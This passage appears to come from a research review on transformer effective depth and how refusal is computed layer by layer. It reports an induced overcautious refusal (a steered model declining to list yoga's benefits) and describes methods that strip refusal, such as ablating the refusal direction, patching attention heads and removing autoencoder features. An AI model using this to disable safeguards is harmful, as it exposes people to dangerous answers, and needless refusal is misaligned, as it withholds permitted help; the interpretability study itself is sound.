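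If a model solves a problem in steps, each step has to come in a later layer than the step it relies on, so problems with more steps should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. But small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, so the transformer design allows this.

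Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning. One of their definitions of effective depth is the layer at which updates switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it. On grade-school math, the switch came at layer 46 in the 64-layer base and instruct models and at layer 42 in the reasoning model of the same depth. The reasoning models apparently do better by writing more tokens rather than by computing more deeply for each one.

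Hu and colleagues also found no consistent difference between easy and hard tasks, but they acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For the smallest reasoning model, a definition based on the logit lens gave layer 1 on grade-school math, layer 20 on a commonsense test, and layer 24 on competition math.

Averaging over every token of a long answer could hide differences between problems. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this by using family puzzles with one-word answers. In a two-step puzzle, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The main test used puzzles of up to ten steps. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to short puzzles started to appear a few layers earlier than those to long ones. Smaller models showed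 little difference.

When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of smaller models on the puzzles, the difference became clearer, but the models lost their general language ability. Adjusting only the attention modules preserved that ability. The answers then became readable at similar depths for short and long puzzles, although activation patching showed that the models still used more layers to combine information across tokens for the long ones. Training can therefore change how a model uses its depth, but the need to preserve its other abilities, which also applies in safety training, may limit the change.

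*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that early layers identify an intermediate fact and later layers then use it. However, a question that takes a person several steps may take a model fewer.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly. At the last token of the question, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate fact only at layer 19.4. This is hard to explain if the model worked through the steps in order, but it does not prove that the model skipped them, because a fact can be readable before the model uses it.

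### Extra layers as averaging

Deeper models generally perform better, and this needs another explanation if their extra layers do not carry out extra steps. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most layers apply roughly the same transformation, each with its own error, and that these errors partly cancel.

Suppose a model has $\ell$ layers and each contributes an error of size $1/\ell$. If the errors are independent, their sum grows with the square root of their number, so the total error is about $\sqrt{\ell}\times 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near the best possible output, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) rises with the square of the error. The part of the loss due to limited depth should therefore be proportional to $1/\ell$, so doubling the number of layers should halve it.

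Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on the number of layers, $\ell$, fell as $\ell^{-1.2}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. In Pythia models, most middle layers turned the residual stream by a similar small angle, which was smaller in deeper models, and successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions. An alternative theory, in which layers trace a smooth path in small steps, predicts an exponent of 3 for fully trained models. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rigorously rule out other mechanisms.

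They also allow that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. When they traced how Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found an earlier group of layers that gathered information about the Space Needle and a later group that extracted the city. A deeper model could have more layers in each group but the same number of stages. Refusal could work this way too, with one group of layers recognizing a harmful request and another producing the response. The loss formula would not reveal this, because it describes average loss over ordinary text.

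### Computation that layers produce only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured directly how much layers depend on one another, and followed this dependence through training. Let $g_i(h)$ be the update that layer $i$ adds when it receives the stream $h$. Running layer $i$ and then layer $j$ gives

$$h+g_i(h)+g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)$$

Without layer $i$, layer $j$ would have added $g_j(h)$. The part of its update that depends on layer $i$ is therefore

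$$\delta_{ij}(h)=g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)-g_j(h)$$

This is the two-layer "connected component". It is zero if layer $j$ adds the same update either way. An experimenter can obtain it by comparing runs with different layers switched on, as Yan and colleagues did for image networks. Write $F^S(h)$ for the result of running only the layers in the set $S$. With neither layer, the result is $h$ itself, and

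$$\delta_{ij}(h)=F^{\{i,j\}}(h)+h-F^{\{j\}}(h)-F^{\{i\}}(h)$$

For any set of layers $T$, the general formula is

$$U_T(h)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}F^S(h)$$

The joint effect of three layers is the result of running all three, minus the result of each pair, plus the result of each single layer, minus the original input. Kim and Lim applied the same method to windows of two to six adjacent layers, which needs at most 64 runs per window.

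They divided the size of each connected component by the size of the update that the last layer in the window actually makes. This ratio can exceed 1 because the formula adds and subtracts vectors that may point in different directions, so it is not a share of the update.

Their seven models came from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, whose developers published checkpoints from different stages of training. The measure grew over training in all 35 combinations of model and window size. They then deleted the connected component from the stream during a run and compared the damage with that from deleting a random direction of equal size. The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, with damage measured as the factor by which perplexity rose. Higher perplexity means worse predictions of text.

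| Layers in window | Measure before training | Measure at last checkpoint | Damage from deleting the component | Damage from deleting a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 809 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 63 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1,472 | 162 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 1,253 | 898 |

Deleting the connected component did more damage than deleting a random direction in all 35 cases, though sometimes only slightly more. In Amber-7B with windows of four layers, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random direction. A random direction is also a lenient comparison. Pythia-6.9B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, and later layers probably respond weakly to most random directions in it, whereas the connected component consists of vectors that the model's layers produce. Deleting an equally large piece of a layer's ordinary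 update would be a stricter test of whether the joint computation is especially important.

These results are evidence against the idea that layers work independently, but a component that involves six layers need not be a chain of six layers. Suppose five layers each add a small amount to the stream without affecting one another, and a neuron in the sixth responds only when all five amounts are present. The component would involve all six layers, but each path to the neuron would include only one of the five layers and the sixth. The same would be true of a refusal neuron that combined five separate signs of harm, one from each of the five layers.

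### Why a low effective depth does not mean idle layers

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* gives scores below 2 for 15 of 16 language models, including one with 64 layers. It warns that, because of how the formula works, these low scores don't show that nearly all of the models' layers are redundant.

The measure compares the residual stream after layers $i$ and $j$ across 10,000 texts, using a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. For a model with $L$ layers, the formula simplifies to

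$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}s_{ij}}$$

which is one divided by the average similarity. If the states after different layers were all unrelated, the score would be $L$. If they were all alike, it would be 1.

Now suppose that every layer adds an equally large update, unrelated to all the others. This is as diverse as the layers' work could be. The stream after layer $j$ contains $j$ updates, and it shares $i$ of them with the stream after an earlier layer $i$, so their similarity is $i/j$. Over all pairs with $i<j$, these similarities add up to $L(L-1)/4$. Counting each pair in both orders, and adding the $L$ comparisons of a layer with itself, gives

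$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{L+L(L-1)/2}=\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

For 32 layers this is 1.94, and it stays below 2 for any number of layers. The score is low because a running sum always resembles its own earlier values.

Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, scored 1.47. A version with random weights scored about 1.1, so the trained model's low score has little to do with what it learned. Most models scored below the reference value of $2L/(L+1)$, largely because their updates resemble one another. This need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding of largely unrelated directions, because the similarity measure ignores rotations. Two layers can count as similar even if they write the same information in different directions.

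A small update can also have a large effect on behavior. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing one direction from the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions. A layer that wrote only along that direction could determine whether a model refuses while barely changing the similarity between layers.

The term "effective depth" refers to several measures, which give very different values for models with the same number of layers. The first three rows below are for the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on grade-school math, and the last is for Qwen3.5-27B on web text. Both models have 64 layers.

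| Source | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Layer where updates switch from opposing the stream to reinforcing it | 46 |
| Hu and colleagues | Layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 57 |
| Hu and colleagues | Layer where the overlap between the logit lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3 | 59 |
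| *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* | One divided by the average similarity between layers | 1.34 |

None of these values is the number of modules on a path.

### How the findings fit together

For two adjacent layers, Csordás and colleagues and Kim and Lim measure the same thing. Csordás and colleagues' skipping score divides the change in the second layer's update by the size of that update, which is exactly Kim and Lim's normalized two-layer connected component. They seem to disagree about whether layers build on one another, but they summarize their measurements differently. Csordás and colleagues took the highest score over tokens and compared the two halves of the stack, while Kim and Lim averaged over tokens and over windows throughout the stack. An average of 0.54 in Pythia-6.9B is compatible with strong dependence among early layers and weak dependence among late ones.

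Kim and Lim's tests, which removed whole blocks of layers, support this for most of their models. In six of the seven, the four-layer window with the strongest joint computation was in the lower half of the stack. Removing that window (layers 3 to 6) from Pythia-6.9B raised perplexity from 19 to 8,146, while removing the window with the weakest joint computation (layers 22 to 25) raised it only to 40. The exception was Amber-7B, whose strongest window was at layers 27 to 30.

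Late layers can also work independently of one another while still depending on early ones. Each may read a result produced by a long chain of early modules, then add its own contribution to the output. Such a path passes through many modules in the lower half of the network and few in the upper half. This structure is also compatible with averaging, if several layers share the work of each stage. On this view, many language models fall between an ensemble of shallow networks and a single chain through every layer.

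The design of the skip connection affects the division. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 400 million parameters and ten designs, then applied the skipping score to layers in the last three quarters of each stack. In the 32-layer models, about 1% of the scores exceeded 0.45 with ordinary skip connections, compared with about 16% with Full AttnRes, where each module reads a learned mixture of all earlier outputs, and 7% with HC, which keeps several residual streams side by side. Predictions from these two designs also improved as the researchers made the models deeper and narrower, whereas those from the ordinary design got worse.

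Wang and colleagues report that related designs are entering large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. But more restricted versions of the two designs benefited less consistently from added depth. The training schedule can matter too. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models make more use of their late layers when developers add layers during training. Findings about refusal in ordinary transformers may therefore not carry over to newer designs.

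### What this suggests about refusal

These studies used math problems, factual questions, family puzzles, web text and Wikipedia. None used prompts that a model would refuse, so their results suggest what to expect of refusal but are not evidence about it.

If refusal follows the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, the last position of the prompt, where the response begins, mainly uses what the first half of the layers computed at the words of the request. Within those layers, judging the request could take a chain of up to 80 modules or a single attention head. Late layers would then turn the result into "I cannot", many of them independently of each other. Removing any one of these late layers would probably leave the refusal intact, but this would not show that the whole path from request to refusal is short.

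Weakening the lower and upper halves of the model separately would be more informative than weakening every module at once. If refusal needs a long chain of modules in the lower half, modestly weakening that half should disrupt refusal more than weakening the upper half by the same amount. If refusal needs only one early module, it should persist under either change for as long as the model writes coherent text.

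Curth and colleagues' puzzles suggest that a larger model might reach a refusal several layers earlier for a blatant request than for one whose harm depends on context. Their method suits this question because many refusals begin with a predictable token, such as "I". It would need a comparison with harmless prompts, however, because an "I" in the logit lens at an early layer may only be a guess at a common word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers tend to favor frequent tokens before later layers use the context.

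## How a refusal is assembled from layer to layer

Gemma 2B IT, a small Google chat model with 18 layers, refuses the request "Write a manual on how to assemble a bomb" but complies if the last word is "table". Tan's *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT* uses this pair of prompts and two similar pairs to trace a refusal through the layers. The prompts in each pair differ in one word, so all the information that distinguishes them starts at that word's position and then has to reach the last position of the prompt.

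Tan ran the model on the harmless prompt and patched in the residual stream from the harmful one, one layer and position at a time. Tan measured refusal as the logit of "I", the usual first word of Gemma's refusals, minus the mean of the other logits. Up to about layer 6, patching had an effect only at the word "bomb", where it recovered the whole difference in this measure between the prompts. After layer 12, it had an effect only at the last position. Between these layers, the effect gradually moved from "bomb" to the last position.

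Tan then replaced the outputs of whole groups of modules in a harmful run with their outputs from a harmless run. Replacing any one of four groups removed at least half of the difference. One group was the MLPs of the first six layers at the word "bomb". The other three, all at the last position, were the attention modules of the middle six layers, the MLPs of the same layers, and the MLPs of the last six layers.

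This suggests that the route passes through at least three modules in sequence. An early MLP adds to what the stream holds about "bomb", a middle attention module carries the result to the last position, and a late MLP helps turn it into "I". The longest route within Tan's four groups passes through six early MLPs, 12 middle modules and six late MLPs, or 24 modules in total. The minimum of three assumes that the same signal passes through all the groups. This is likely if each group accounts for at least half of the effect, but not certain, because the effects may not be additive.

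Tan looked for a more precise circuit but did not find one. Patching a single module usually did nothing, because many modules contribute and others compensate when one changes. Replacing the outputs of eight middle-layer heads that attend from the last position to the harmful word removed 90% of the difference, and the model then complied with all three harmful requests. But interfering with the same heads did not reduce refusals of more varied prompts. The three-step route may be particular to short requests that a single word makes harmful.

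Attention heads also contribute to refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *refusal mechanisms initial experiments with llama 2 7b chat*, patching six heads from harmful prompts into harmless ones produced a partial refusal, and doubling their contribution made the refusal more explicit.

### The refusal direction

Much of what the middle layers pass on seems to lie along one direction in the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues find this refusal direction with a difference of means. They ran each of their 13 chat models, which have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the stream at every layer $l$ and at each formatting token $i$ that follows the instruction. If $\mu_i^{(l)}$ is the mean over the harmful instructions and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ the mean over the harmless ones, the difference is

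$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and token pair. The researchers then tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and picked the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, with little change to the model's other behavior.

To remove the direction, they scale the chosen vector to length one, written $\hat r$, and subtract the part of the stream that lies along it:

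$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

They do this at every layer and every position, both before and after the attention module. To add the direction, they use the unscaled vector and intervene only at the layer it came from, again at every position:

$$x^{(l)\prime} = x^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

On 100 harmful instructions, removing the direction lowered the models' refusal rates and led them to give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

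Removing the direction at every layer cuts every route that uses it, short or long. Adding the direction is a little more informative, because it shows that the layers above the point of intervention can turn the signal into a refusal, which limits the length of the remaining route. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), the most effective vector for Llama-3.1-8B came from layer 13 of 32. About 40 of the model's 64 modules lie above that point, and the signal could pass through all of them or very few. The difference of means gives only a layer number, which does not show how long the chain that produced the signal was.

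Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for "cones", sets of directions in which every mixture with non-negative weights controls refusal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, some based on safety and others on a model's limited abilities or an unclear request. The directions differ, but steering along any of them has much the same effect of increasing refusals, whether or not the request should be refused. Several directions could mean several routes, or a single route carrying a signal that occupies several dimensions.

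### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the formatting tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful.

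*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) calls the first part detection and the second routing, the learned process that determines which kind of response a detected concept leads to. Frank tested this on political censorship in models from Chinese developers, where the same question can lead to a refusal, propaganda or a plain factual answer. In nine models, a probe (a simple linear classifier trained on the residual stream) perfectly separated sensitive questions from neutral ones at every layer tested.

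This result meant very little, because in Qwen3-8B a probe separated food from technology equally well, and from layer 3 onwards so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. The stream has 4,096 dimensions and there were only 48 prompts, so a probe could have fit almost any labelling of them. Frank therefore trained the probe on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, accuracy was between 93.8% and 100% in eight models, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels scored about chance on held-out prompts.

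The models therefore had a general representation of political sensitivity but responded in very different ways. When Frank removed the corresponding direction from four of them, three mostly gave accurate answers and the fourth often made up events.

The held-out tests also limit how long the detection path can be. In Qwen3-8B, the probe recognized questions about Tiananmen and COVID perfectly by layer 3, after at most about eight modules, but did not reach its best result on Tibet until layer 12. These tests used only a handful of prompts per topic. The study gives no layer for routing. Frank infers routing from interventions that change the response but leave detection intact, and describes it as a function of the model rather than a component in a specific place.

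Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tried to connect the two stages to particular kinds of module. They trained probes on the output of each module in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. To measure refusal, the researchers applied the logit lens before and after each module and calculated

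$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

where $z(h)$ holds the logits read from the stream $h$, $\mathcal R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals and $\mathcal C$ a set typical of compliance. A module "writes" refusal if it raises this score more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. By this measure, the MLPs together wrote more refusal than the attention modules in all 18 instruction-tuned models. In the median model, the last quarter of the layers contributed 64% of the MLPs' positive writing.

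Weng and colleagues then tested whether one stage depends on the other. They patched early attention outputs, which shifted the final refusal score, and reset the later MLPs to their original outputs. Resetting the MLPs undid a substantial part of the shift, much more than resetting later attention modules did. Part of the refusal signal must therefore pass through at least two modules, an attention module and then an MLP. Because they reset the MLPs as a group, the result does not show whether the signal passes through one MLP or several in sequence.

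The prominence of late MLPs is harder to interpret. The logit lens can miss a signal that does not yet resemble the word "I" or "cannot". If a middle layer has already determined the refusal and a late MLP only converts that signal into words, the logit lens attributes the refusal to the late MLP.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, propose three stages. "Detection heads" shift their attention toward a harmful word, "safety neurons" in the MLPs write along the refusal direction, and "refusal heads" write along the same direction while the model generates its response. Zeroing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads' contribution, and zeroing the neurons weakened it more, so the refusal heads depend on both groups. To call this a three-stage chain, one would also want to see the detection heads lose their influence when the neurons are held fixed. Chu and colleagues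 also average each refusal head's contribution over the whole response, so some of these heads may help continue a refusal that other modules started.

### A gate head and its amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) proposes a circuit of attention heads that carries out routing. In this circuit, a "gate" head in the middle layers responds to the detected content, and several later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal toward refusal.

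Frank began the search in Qwen3-8B with all 1,152 attention heads and 24 pairs of prompts, each containing a politically sensitive question and a similar neutral one. Frank narrowed the heads to ten candidates by weakening the detection direction in individual heads, then tested the candidates on 120 pairs using activation interchange, a form of activation patching. The tests measured how low a probability the model assigned to the start of a plain answer, taken from its response to the neutral prompt. This probability is lower after the sensitive prompt, which creates a gap between the two prompts.

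Interchange works in both directions. The necessity test runs the model on the sensitive prompt but replaces one head's output with that head's output from the neutral prompt. If the gap shrinks, the head was carrying relevant information. The sufficiency test runs the model on the neutral prompt with the head's output from the sensitive prompt, to see whether this alone starts to open a gap. An amplifier should have a large effect in the necessity test but a small one in the sufficiency test, because it has little to strengthen when nothing upstream has started the signal.

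Head 17 in layer 17 had the highest combined score in Qwen3-8B. Swapping it changed the gap by only about 1%, but none of 10,000 randomized comparisons matched its score. The head attended mainly to the sensitive word in sensitive questions, but to punctuation in neutral questions with the same syntax. The amplifiers attended mostly to formatting tokens.

Frank then removed the gate and measured the direct effect of later heads on the refusal logits. The table gives the results for the three fully analyzed models.

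| Model | Gate | Necessity (share of gap) | Sufficiency (share of gap) | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The last column is the clearest evidence in this work for a chain. One of the weakened heads in Qwen3-8B is in layer 22. Since the test measured that head's direct effect, the route from gate to amplifier to output has a length of at least two. It could pass through as many as 45 modules, including the two heads, since 34 modules come before the gate and nine lie between the heads. The knockout test doesn't show where in this range the true length falls.

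Detection would add another step, but the evidence for its place in the chain is weaker. The detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16, just below the gate. Steering the stream at the detection layer lowered Qwen's refusal rate on questions about Tiananmen from 100% to zero. The signal evidently matters, but it may affect the response through other heads or MLPs as well as through the gate. MLPs account for about 23% of the direct contributions to Qwen's refusal logits, and Frank has not yet analyzed that share in detail.

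Removing the gate alone also does little to stop refusals. With no intervention, Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests that human raters scored, and without its gate it refused 32. It refused only 8 when Frank intervened on ten heads across several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, even intervening on several groups of heads hardly changed the refusal rate. Other routes must be able to produce a refusal when the gate is missing. Qwen is a weaker test of refusal because it refused only 9 of the 120 political questions before any intervention.

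Frank screened nine more models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using the same methods except the knockout. In each model, the screen found a head whose replacement reduced the gap, by between 1.0% and 4.7%. The screen ranked heads by the sum of necessity and sufficiency, so a head could rank first without being able to start the signal. The results for these nine models therefore identify candidate heads and their layers, but do not show that any later head depends on them.

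### Which modules write the direction

The refusal direction at a given layer is the sum of what the embedding and all earlier modules contributed to it. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, worked out this sum for four models. For each module $c$, they took the difference $r_c$ between its mean output on harmful and harmless prompts. Its share of the full direction $r^*$ is

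$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c\cdot r^*}{\lVert r^*\rVert^2}$$

They also looked for a small set of modules that would suffice for suppressing refusal, removing the direction from the outputs of selected modules rather than from the whole stream. In each model, 10 to 13 modules were enough, or 28% to 48% of everything that writes to the stream below the layer they studied. Removing the direction from these outputs had 88% to 101% of the effect of the usual intervention. The selected modules themselves wrote 50% to 63% of the direction, and many small contributions made up the rest.

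In all four models, the largest single contribution came from an attention module. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2, an attention module seven to ten layers below the point of measurement contributed more than many closer modules. Its output seems to have traveled up the skip connections almost unchanged, past as many as 20 modules, so at least that part of the path is short. In Mistral Small 3.2, the earliest selected attention module is in layer 8, so at most 17 modules can have helped produce its output.

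Even if only a small set of modules writes to the refusal direction, the chain of computation leading to a refusal may be long. Removing the refusal direction from a module's output leaves the rest of that output for later modules to use. For example, a module outside the set might detect a mention of explosives and write this along another direction, which an attention module in the set then converts into refusal. The decomposition gives each module's layer and the size of its write, but not which writes depend on which others.

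Siu and colleagues attribute the largest writes to attention, while Weng and colleagues emphasize MLPs. Siu's group measured a direction in the middle layers, whereas Weng's group measured refusal words, which become readable later. But Tan measured a direction similar to Siu's in Gemma 2B IT and found that MLPs in the middle layers wrote much of it. The relative contributions of attention and MLPs probably vary between models.

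### A gradual build-up

The refusal signal grows over many layers. Prakash and colleagues compared the residual stream with the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the similarity increased steadily up to the layer from which they took the direction. Some of this increase is expected because the residual stream is a running sum, but the similarity was markedly higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

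Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tracked the first token instead. They used the tuned lens, which works like the logit lens but first applies a correction trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The prompts were questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the probability of a token that begins refusals, such as "I", rose gradually from about layer 11, and rose further for questions the model usually refuses.

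When Epifantsev and colleagues posed the same questions as multiple choice, the models almost never refused. The probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. In Llama, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of the refusal token from under 0.01 to 0.05. Answering and refusing therefore compete to some extent. The long-path account would predict this if the route to an answer is shorter than the route to a refusal, but the experiment does not show that it is. The letter appears abruptly and the refusal slowly, but either pattern could come from a chain of modules or from several working in parallel. The tuned lens is also trained to predict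 the final output, so it may register a refusal once it is predictable, before the model has computed it.

Prakash and colleagues studied refusal with sparse autoencoders, networks that break the stream down into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 110 features that had to be removed to make the model comply, but 77 of these were inactive on the prompts in question. When the researchers removed only the active ones, they overcame refusal on 372 prompts instead of about 600. Removing earlier features probably causes inactive ones in later layers to switch on. This is an unusual dependent step because it occurs only after someone has interfered with the model.

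### Refusal in models without attention

State-space models carry information from one token to the next by updating a running state, whereas transformers use attention to look back at earlier tokens. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compares a state-space model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, with a transformer, Llama-3.1-8B. Rotating one model's internal space was enough to align it with the other's. Transferring Llama's refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba and removing it there made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests about as often as removing its own refusal direction did. Removing a random direction had far less effect. The transfer also worked, though less strongly, in RWKV-6, which uses another kind of recurrence.

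Falcon-Mamba has neither attention modules nor MLPs, so a refusal direction does not require the sequence of attention and MLP that Weng and colleagues describe. The comparison is weak evidence about the number of steps, because two models can arrive at the same representation by chains of different lengths. Length is also less clear in a state-space model, where a single module can carry a signal from "bomb" to the end of the prompt but does so through one state update per token.

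### Chains of features

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to a step-by-step account of a refusal. The nodes are features learned as a substitute for the model's MLPs, and the edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another on a given prompt. When the model is asked how to make a bomb, it activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those activate general features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote "I" as the first token of the response.

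That makes four groups of features in sequence. In one test on a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, artificially activating a "make a bomb" feature could make the model refuse immediately, while activating features for the word "bomb" never made refusal the most likely response. The step from recognizing the word to recognizing the request therefore seems to matter. Refusing to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia requires a similar step, because the model would advertise either product alone and refuses only the toxic combination.

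A single edge in these graphs may stand for more than one module, because a feature can feed the outputs of several later MLPs at once. Four groups of features may therefore involve more than four modules. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, which hides any chain that works by changing where a head attends.

In preliminary work on the same model, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) describe a hidden chain of this kind. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first announced a harmful purpose. In most cases the model still represented the correct answer. A feature they call "refuse and redirect" altered the queries of the attention heads that normally select the answer, which drew their attention away from it. Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

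At least two modules must act in sequence, one that writes the feature and one that attends differently because of it. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer, by contrast, did not reliably restore accuracy. Goel and colleagues suggest that evidence of harm may accumulate over many layers before it reaches the refusal feature. That would put most of the path's length before the refusal feature, but it would also be consistent with many short paths that meet at a single feature.

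### Refusals that run through written reasoning

The path-length limits so far apply to one pass through the network, in which a signal can go through each module at most once. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and each token it writes enters the first layer on the next pass. In a model with 36 layers, one pass allows a chain of at most 72 modules. After 100 tokens of reasoning, the limit is 101 times as high, or 7,272. Each return to the first layer carries only the information in the choice of one token, but the text as a whole can hold a lot of information.

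In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether refusals use this. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five answers for each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when the researchers fixed the chain, which would have made no difference if the models had decided before they began to reason. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, fixing the chain left almost no variation.

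To find where in the chain of thought the model settled on refusing or complying, researchers regenerated the text from successive sentences onward. They used prompts where the chain of thought made the most difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled gradually. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence often decided it. On a request about identity theft, that model always refused when its reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it. When the reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it, the model almost always complied. So even a long chain of thought may contain a short path to refusal, in which one sentence decides the outcome and the rest follows from it.

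Weng and colleagues found a different pattern in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models. Harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal until the answer began. Their combined score, which measures support for refusal words as the next token, then jumped to a median of 16.8. With reasoning switched off, the figure at the same point was 13.9. The score could stay low even after a model had decided to refuse, because a model would not be expected to write "I'm sorry" in the middle of its reasoning. It may already have recorded its decision in the reasoning text.

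Removing a refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The last stage of refusal could still be simple. When asked for help with a fentanyl laboratory, GPT-OSS-20B wrote "This is disallowed content" in its reasoning. A single attention head could in principle detect that conclusion and start the refusal, but the computation leading up to that point would already have passed through thousands of modules.

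## Whether refusal rests on a few neurons, heads or layers

Researchers have looked for the smallest part of a model that its refusals depend on, and their answers range from a single neuron to no compact part at all. These studies mostly measure how many components a refusal depends on, which is different from how many modules its path crosses. Finding a small part near the output therefore doesn't necessarily support the short-path account, even if that part resembles a filter added after the rest of the computation.

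### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched for the neurons behind refusal in Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 36 layers and 350,208 MLP neurons. They measured refusal by the "logit gap", which is the mean logit of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", minus the mean logit of tokens that open a compliant reply, such as "Sure". They ran each harmful prompt twice, the second time with adjacent letters swapped in its key words, and gave each neuron the score

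$$I_n = (d\cdot w_n)\,(\tilde a_n - a_n)$$

Here $d$ is the direction in the residual stream along which the gap grows, $w_n$ is the vector the neuron writes, and $a_n$ and $\tilde a_n$ are its activations on the normal and scrambled prompts. If a neuron adds 0.5 to the gap per unit of activation, and its activation falls by 2 when the letters are scrambled, its score is $-1$. The researchers ranked neurons by the absolute value of this score.

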